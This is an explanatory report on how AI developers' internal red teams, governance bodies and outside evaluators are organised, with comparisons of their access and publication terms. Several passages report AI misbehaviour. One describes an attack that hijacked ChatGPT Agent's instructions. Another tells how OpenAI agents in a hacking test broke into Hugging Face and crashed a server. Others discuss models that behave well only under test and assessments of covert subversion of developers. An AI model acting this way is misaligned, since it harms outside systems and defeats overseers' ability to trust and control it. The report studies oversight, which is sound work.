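CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how quickly an attack's success rate can change. Its team at first believed that the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. A retest at that stage might have recorded no successes, however many attempts were made. Then the team combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the agent's instructions, and the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. The team had found a better attack on a product that was no weaker than before.

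NIST concludes that evaluations have to adapt, because red-teaming can expose new weaknesses in systems that already withstand known attacks. A public competition is one way to do adaptive testing at scale. NIST describes one that CAISI ran with the UK institute, several AI companies and the AI security firm Gray Swan, in which participants tried to invent new attacks on AI agents.

When attackers adapt, the amount of skilled work needed to find the next successful attack is a more useful measure than the failure rate. A developer could report it in the system card for each round of testing, along with the access the testers had. If a team needed 3 hours to break the safeguards in the first round and 80 in the last, the fixes made an attacker's job much harder. If it needed about 3 hours every time, the developer was fixing individual attacks without making new ones harder to find.

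## How separate the internal red team is from the teams building the model

Outside testers reported many of the faults described so far. A developer's own red team usually gets earlier and fuller access to the model, but it works for the company whose launch it might delay. If the team also reports to the manager in charge of that launch, it may find fewer serious faults, or its findings may be ignored.

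Pressure to launch can weaken red-team testing even when everyone is honest. A tester with three days left can look for faults that engineers could fix by Friday, or for one that might take a month to fix, and will know which the manager would prefer. A manager who gets a worrying result can reasonably ask for another run, and the launch date may come before the new results.

For a dangerous fault to change a release, somebody has to find it, report it clearly enough to show how serious it is, and get someone with authority to act. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the company deals with about 73% of such faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If pressure to launch cuts the second and third steps to 60%, it deals with about 32%, even though its testers are as skilled as before. These rates are illustrative, but the third step did fail when OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite its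 testers' unease.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk into *three lines of defence*. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out what the lines would be in an AI company:

- **First line:** the research and product teams, who build the model and manage the risks it creates.
- **Second line:** risk, legal and compliance staff, who advise the first line but also monitor and challenge it.
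- **Third line:** internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

The first and second lines are both part of management, so a safety team that reports to an executive is on the second line at best, however independent its members feel.

A red team could sit on any of the three lines. Product engineers can attack their own filters, risk specialists can help them do it better, and internal auditors can commission a red team to check whether the others missed anything. An outsider therefore can't tell much from the name "red team" without knowing who commissioned the work and who receives the report.

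Schuett's best argument for the third line is that the board needs an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to the executives, because non-executive directors work part time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. An outside auditor can fill some of this role, but may lack context and usually sees the company only at one moment.

The arrangement has well-known weaknesses. Second-line staff can pick up the attitudes of the profit-seeking staff they work beside, or lack the skill to challenge them. They may also not realize that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. When several groups are responsible for a risk, each may assume another has dealt with it.

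Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the fall they perceived may not have been real. An outsider should therefore give a company little credit for showing three lines on its organisation chart, and more for evidence that the third line has found problems.

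### Effective challenge

US bank supervisors ask a more direct question, which is whether the people checking a model can change it. Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses. The Federal Reserve and OCC, in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), called for "effective challenge" of these models by objective, informed people. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) They said that it depends on three things:

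- **Incentives.** Challengers have more reason to object if they are separate from the model's developers and if their pay and the company's culture support objecting.
- **Competence.** Challengers need the technical knowledge to analyse the model.
- **Influence.** Challengers need explicit authority, stature in the organisation, and backing from senior management.

The regulators also warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A capability team could likewise look hard for errors in a test that blocked its launch but accept an equally flawed test that cleared it. Even if every correction were right, the combined effect would still favour launching.

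US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but no longer mentions pay, and lists the conditions as expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It is non-binding, and it excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing fast. No AI developer can breach it, but its conditions are still a good basis for questions.

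### Six questions for an outsider

1. **To whom does the red team report?** If the head of safety reports to the head of product, the testers still work for the person who wants to launch.
2. **Who sets its budget and pay?** A bonus tied to shipping on time is a reason not to find a serious fault in the last week.
3. **When does it get the model?** Even an expert team can do little with a version that arrives four days before launch.
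4. **Who can stop a release?** Advising against a launch is a much weaker power than blocking one.
5. **Does the board hear from the red team directly?** A summary by the chief executive may leave out the objection to the chief executive's plan.
6. **Does an overruled objection leave a record?** Without one, nobody can later establish who knew what.

Companies seldom answer all six questions in one place. Job advertisements sometimes name the manager a tester would report to, and court testimony can show how often a committee has used its powers.

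The table gives answers for four developers. OpenAI's answers come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and later statements. Most of the answers for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta come from their 2025 policies, which may have changed. "Not disclosed" means that OpenAI's framework doesn't disclose the answer. "Open" means that the question still has to be put to the company, which may already have disclosed some information.

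| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team's manager | Not disclosed | Open | Open | Open |
| Budget and pay | Chief executive or a delegate provides resources; pay not disclosed | Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw resources; pay open | Open | Open |
| First access to the model | Before deployment, or during development if the forecast risk is severe | Several checkpoints during training | Open | Open |
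| Power to stop a release | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils approved plans for dangerous capabilities | A leadership team |
| Direct line to the board | Board committee can demand reports from leadership; none disclosed for testers | Officer told the board of serious breaches of policy | Open | Open |
| Record of an overruled objection | Advisers' decisions and reasoning kept internally | Open | Open | Open |
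| Executive risk officer in the framework | None | Described in detail | None | None |

The last row comes from Stelling and colleagues, who studied 12 companies and found that only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal audit, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. Governance was also the area where companies had the most to gain from copying each other. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the group's best practices would have scored 75%.

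### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI discloses much more about who makes the decision than about who does the testing. Under its framework, the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them.

OpenAI's leadership can accept any remaining risk and can act without the advisory group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The group aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. That aim is sensible for a minor fault, but it could make members reluctant to recommend a long delay. In Schuett's terms, the group is on the second line. It can challenge the people building the model, but the executive it might have to oppose decides whether its members stay.

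The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has more power. OpenAI (2025), reporting on its voluntary commitments, said that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee remained part of the non-profit that oversees the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release. The terms also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety questions.

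How well the committee can use this power depends on what it knows. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the non-profit had dedicated staff for overseeing the company. As of September 2026, every member of the non-profit's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board. The deadline is one year after the restructuring, in late October, and outsiders can check whether OpenAI meets it.

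Both bodies still existed on November 18, 2026, when OpenAI named them in its statement on managing frontier risk. But OpenAI wrote in that statement that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment. The difference could be loose drafting or a real change, and a journalist could find out which by asking whether the group reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra.

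The rewritten Preparedness Framework should also answer it. The April 2025 version predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention the committee's present powers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that figure is right, safety staff have obtained a large amount of computing power that the capability team also wants, which is better evidence of their influence than a job title.

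OpenAI's promises about its advisers may also be hard to enforce. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. To comply with that law, OpenAI relies on a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. Not For Private Gain objects that this document leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI (2026) replies, in effect, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document refers readers to it for details of who decides. It is unclear whether a court would treat that reference as part of the promise.

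### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave a named executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a say in whether a model met the policy's conditions. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for this post. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Kaplan has the competence and standing for effective challenge, but his main job was the company's research. An officer with no stake in the next model's success would have been better placed to object to it.

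Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the decision to release a model. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can choose a growing share of the board, up to a majority. They could replace directors who ignored a danger. But replacing directors is a slow way to correct a bad release decision, and the trustees can act on a tester's objection only if someone tells them about it.

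Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, councils such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the company's plan when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind's chief operating officer has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which places it within management, like OpenAI's advisory group. Meta's framework of the same month left the decision to a leadership team.

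These descriptions are too old to show that the same posts and councils exist in late 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and became a listed company in November, and a reorganisation can end a council without an announcement. An outsider should look for a dated mention from the past few months, like OpenAI's November statement. Anthropic's share prospectus is a good place to check the Trust's current powers, since a company selling shares has to tell investors who controls its board.

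### Testing the chart against conduct

A veto that somebody has used is much better evidence than one that exists only on paper. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that his committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for more information had also led to delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. A committee that existed only for show would have little reason to delay anything, and a false statement carries more risk for a witness than for someone writing a blog post.

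However, the public account of his testimony doesn't include the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. Two days spent waiting for a missing table would fit his description, and so would two months spent repairing a dangerous fault. OpenAI could publish this much without helping an attacker:

> In 2026 the advisory group recommended against release three times. Leadership followed the recommendation twice and overruled it once. The board committee reviewed the decision to overrule and allowed the release.

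The example is invented. A company that published a line like this every year would find it hard to hide a habit of overruling its advisers.

The power to stop releases also doesn't address dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, after a repair. The campaign could not establish whether the board committee had heard about the earlier problems. An outsider should therefore ask who can stop a test or a training run, as well as a launch.

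Team closures are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI moved most of the staff elsewhere and kept a smaller team under the old name.

Outsiders can look for the work the team used to produce. In its May 2026 governance framework, OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the document, so outsiders can check whether the next version still lists the post and who holds it. They can also check whether later system cards contain the same tests in the same depth.

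Until that is clear, the report should lower a reader's confidence only moderately, because companies reorganise for many reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a real process would face a report like this in 20% of years, and a company without one in 35%. The likelihood ratio is 0.57, so a reader who was 50% confident that the company has a real process would drop to 36%.

Departures are stronger evidence when the person gives a reason and was in a position to know. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His second complaint is firsthand evidence on the budget question, but it's more than two years old, and the monitoring costs reported in August 2026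 suggest that OpenAI has since given safety work more computing power.

By contrast, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack, and Not For Private Gain gives no reason for it. People plan most career moves well in advance, so the timing may be a coincidence. By September Saachi Jain held the post and was explaining on the record why GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet the bar. That suggests the safety team's findings can affect a launch, but it doesn't show whether the team could have stopped it if leadership had disagreed. People who leave without speaking out may still have concerns, since they may own shares or have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

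An auditor could answer most of the questions the table leaves open. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of AI companies should cover how they make safety decisions, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. An auditor could read a year of the advisory group's minutes and ask five testers what happened to their most serious findings, then say with some authority whether the company works the way the chart shows.

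### The case for keeping testers close

Some people would object that separation makes a red team worse. Testers who sit beside the engineers hear about a new ability on the day it appears, know which parts of the system are fragile, and can get a fault fixed in an afternoon. A separate department may receive a nearly finished model and a brief description. Schuett reports a similar complaint that internal auditors in other industries often seem to intervene too late. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance gives this view some support, since it makes the quality of a review depend on its rigour and effectiveness, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation.

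Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 shows why access matters. Apollo warned about an early checkpoint, but only Anthropic's own staff could find that a dataset was missing from the checkpoint's training.

But a red team can work beside the engineers without reporting to their manager. The table extends the earlier calculation to four arrangements, again with invented rates:

| Arrangement | Faults found | Fully reported | Acted on | Dealt with |
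|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team with late access | 70% | 90% | 90% | 57% |
| Close team that reports to the launch manager | 95% | 60% | 60% | 34% |
| The same team, if closeness also speeds up fixes | 95% | 60% | 90% | 51% |
| Close team that reports to someone else | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% |

The third row shows the kind of close team its defenders have in mind, and it nearly matches the separate team. It may well do better on faults that take an afternoon to fix, because nobody has a reason to keep quiet about them. The pressure to keep quiet is greatest for the few faults that would delay a launch, and for those, having an independent manager and being able to report to the board matter more than working near the engineers.

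A weakness of the fourth arrangement is that testers who share lunches and deadlines with the engineers for a year may come to see a launch as the engineers do, no matter who pays them. A company can reduce this risk by rotating testers between projects and asking people who have never worked on the model to attack it before release.

Automated testing doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, but the staff who choose the targets and decide which results to pass on may have bonuses at stake.

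## How free outside evaluators are to look and to publish

An outside evaluator doesn't get a bonus when a model launches, but it often depends on the developer for access to the model, information about it and permission to publish. "Independently tested" can mean that someone spent a week sending prompts to a nearly finished product, or that a team spent three months inside the company reading its data.

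A reader of an outside evaluation can start by asking who chose the evaluator and who paid for the work. It also matters what the evaluator could see, for how long, and whether it could question staff the developer hadn't picked. The last question is who approved the published text. If the developer did, the reader needs to know whether the evaluator could at least say that something was missing.

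Payment is usually the easiest of these to check. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. It has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But a developer that disliked a report could still refuse access next time. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, it did 12 in partnership with a developer, including every test of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. It did the other three without the developer's involvement, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen whose weights anyone can download.

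### How much an evaluator can see

Evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and time. With the most limited access, they can only type prompts and read replies, as any customer could. Deeper access lets them switch off safeguards, read the model's reasoning, compare checkpoints, or retrain the model and inspect its internal workings. The information they need includes the training data, the settings the product runs under, the developer's own test results, and the details of its safeguards. Without that information, an evaluator may spend days attacking a filter that the developer has already replaced.

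Some evaluators get no time with a model before release, others get less than a week, and the longest assessments last more than 20 business days. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator with more time can write tests for the particular model, find mistakes in those tests and rerun them.

Extra time doesn't make up for shallow access. Models are getting better at telling a test from real use, and Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that a deceptive model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. More weeks of prompting would only give such a model more chances to look harmless, so Apollo argues that evaluators need deeper access. The problem can also leave an evaluator with nothing firm to report, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

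Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company says on trust. Levels 2 and 3 add access, time and independent checks on the company's account. At level 4, auditors verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. A business choosing a writing assistant may need only level 1, but a government relying on a foreign rival's promise to stop training would want level 4.

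Developers have reasons to limit access, since competitors could copy what an evaluator learns and attackers could exploit it. Evaluators may also need to hide their test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. An evaluator that runs its tests on the developer's computers may have to reveal those questions.

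### Checking the developer's evidence or producing new evidence

Some outside evaluators review evidence the developer already has, and others run their own tests. The term "independent evaluation" tends to cover both in press releases, but the two approaches can fail in different ways.

METR has done several reviews of the first kind for Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could judge whether the deletions changed the argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions of the review with an explanation of their differences.

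That published disagreement makes METR's more favourable reviews more informative, since readers learn nothing from a reviewer that approves everything. But a reviewer that works from documents has to assume that the developer answers its questions honestly. If Anthropic had omitted an unfavourable experiment from the documents, METR might never have known to ask about it.

An evaluator that runs its own tests can find faults nobody at the company thought to look for. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which the outside team uses its own methods. For GPT-5, this testing covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. But such tests may reveal little about how the company uses the model internally.

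METR combined the two approaches in early 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then wrote the public report after the developers approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies and did not tie the work to a product launch, so a developer could not steer the assessment towards a model already known to be harmless.

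### What contracts let evaluators publish

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which require the testers to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the terms, because readers can now take them into account. A company may want approval only to protect secrets and correct errors, but unless the contract limits its grounds for refusal, it can also block publication of a bad result.

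How much this power matters depends on what outsiders know about the testing. Suppose an evaluator would report a serious fault in 60% of faulty models and, by mistake, in 10% of sound ones. A clean report is 2.25 times as likely if the model is sound (0.90 ÷ 0.40), so a reader who gave the model a 50% chance of being sound would raise that to 69%.

Suppose the company quietly hires three such evaluators, working independently, and approves only clean reports for publication. It will get at least one clean report for 99.9% of sound models (1 − 0.1³) and 78% of faulty ones (1 − 0.6³). The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.27, and a reader who sees a clean report can be only 56% confident that the model is sound. The report is weak evidence even though the evaluator who wrote it was honest and free to look, because the company chose which report the public saw.

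A company can limit this problem by naming its evaluators before they start. If it names one and no report appears, readers will suspect a bad result. With the figures above, the likelihood ratio for that silence is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.17, if only bad reports go unpublished. This would lower a reader's belief that the model is sound from 50% to 14%. These numbers are illustrative, but a missing report can be evidence of a bad result, so outsiders should keep a list of announced evaluations and check later which ones produced a report.

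Developers' terms are easier to compare when every developer is asked the same questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asks developers in a questionnaire whether they commissioned outside tests before release, who ran the tests and which risks the tests covered. OpenAI answered that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. But some people testing o3 had less than a week, so a company can do well on access to model versions and badly on testing time.

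Restrictions on publishing can be tight even when evaluators have deep access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to attack its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. They said they expected more transparency in future.

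### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in his essay on pacing the frontier. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The pledges came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, which outside researchers helped investigate.

Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked all frontier companies to meet five conditions:

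- **Independence.** Evaluators control their own text, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no reward that depends on what they find.
- **Variety.** The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect a few critical interests such as security and privacy.
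- **Protection.** The company cannot retaliate over an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator's funding would survive one.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could plausibly claim to have kept the accord by hiring an auditor for a narrow review, even if that review fell far short of the Forum's conditions and of what Altman had promised.

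Anthropic has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Their expertise is quite different, in line with the Forum's second condition. But consulting firms often have many commercial ties to technology companies, so an outsider should ask Accenture what other work it does with Anthropic.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The dispute over the dismissals is partly about how employees dealt with outside evaluators.

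Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Wang said the dismissals were a signal to the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

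Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. He denied sharing any and called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI rejects all of this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in a public letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

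The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because an employee could tell METR something he thought its investigation needed while his employer considered the same disclosure a serious breach. To decide who was right, someone would need to know what each person shared, with whom, and what the rules allowed at the time. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the three addressed in their letter, could find this out and publish a conclusion without revealing any secrets.

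Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI answered that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in November it named METR among them. That is evidence against a complete withdrawal, although METR's new assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed. The effect on other employees is harder to see from outside. Those who remember the dismissals might give guarded answers when an evaluator interviews them, whatever the real reason for the dismissals was.

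### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on November 16 that four organisations would assess its models from inside the company: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). The table compares their terms. "Open" marks a term that a reader should ask the parties about.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
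|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months | Open | Six weeks from early December | Open |
| **Scope** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a test of monitoring to follow | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | The insides of models, to monitor and debug training |
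| **Staff access** | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Open | Researchers OpenAI approves beforehand | Open |
| **Redaction rights** | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Open | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Open |
| **Payment** | Open | None, under METR's general policy | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs | Open |

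OpenAI made a missing report easier to notice by naming the four before they had finished. Apollo has promised two reports, one on what training rewards and one on testing, internal use and detection. Its team of six will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from OpenAI's post:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
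3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These safety claims are unusually good because evidence could show each of them to be false. A single clear attempt in the internal records would refute the third. The first is harder to settle because OpenAI will provide *selected* checkpoints and *relevant* training data, so Apollo may not be able to tell whether something outside the selection rewarded the wrong behaviour.

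Apollo's own text has the most careful rules on publication. Under these rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

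That last rule discourages OpenAI from refusing lightly, because readers would learn of the refusal. The rule on unfavourable findings is harder to enforce. Almost any serious finding about an unreleased model will rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could legitimately remove the evidence and leave only the conclusion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore look first at the list of questions Apollo could not assess.

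Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more restrictive deal just as openly. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model, so it could not tell the public if it found that one deceives its users. OpenAI can also ask to have any non-public information removed, a much broader category than the critical interests in the Forum's letter.

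Two other terms partly make up for this. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. Outsiders can count the refusals and compare them with those in the fuller assessment that both sides intend to begin in early 2027.

METR's arrangement with OpenAI is not fully settled. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that it intends to conduct two assessments with METR. The first covers a very large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within that run and can question checkpoints from it. Agreement on the second, a test of monitoring, is only preliminary. A single run is a sensible place to begin, but METR's results will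 not show whether OpenAI's other models behave the same way.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to improve the models, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, compares this to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI safer by helping it fix problems, but it is weak evidence as independent confirmation of OpenAI's safety claims.

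### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors could investigate and gave each one different terms. It also cited a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

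Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This restriction may matter more than the missing documents, because employees can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked, and they are less likely to do so if their employer will know they tried.

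OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and ask the company to confirm things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides can be right, because "deep" and "employee-like" mean different things. Employees at a large company can't see everything either, so "employee-like" needs a definition. METR gave a reasonable one in October: evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. An OpenAI employee studying deception could presumably message a colleague without asking for permission. The November terms fall short of that standard, and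 Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI has some reason to be cautious. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive. These risks justify company-issued devices and background checks, but they are a weaker reason for choosing whom an evaluator may talk to, since someone trusted with data from OpenAI's largest training run already knows things a rival would pay for.

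OpenAI also changed the promise it measured itself against. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September 12 pledge, and worried that it was retreating to the weaker commitment. He still welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners were credible. That seems fair for a first phase. If the 2027 assessments have the same lists of approved staff, it will be harder to call those lists temporary.

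### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's most revealing work of 2026 came from an investigation that Anthropic had arranged before Amodei's pledge. METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29 and published its report on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

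METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. It used an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, and compared how fast Anthropic's best scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

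In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its development 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody could have calculated it from public information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind the acceleration were internal, and that three of them finished training between July and October.

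METR also had enough context to discount a more dramatic number from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model as without AI. An outsider who had seen only the polls might have drawn a far more alarming conclusion. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times faster at half their work and no faster at the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the company moves only 1.85 times as fast.

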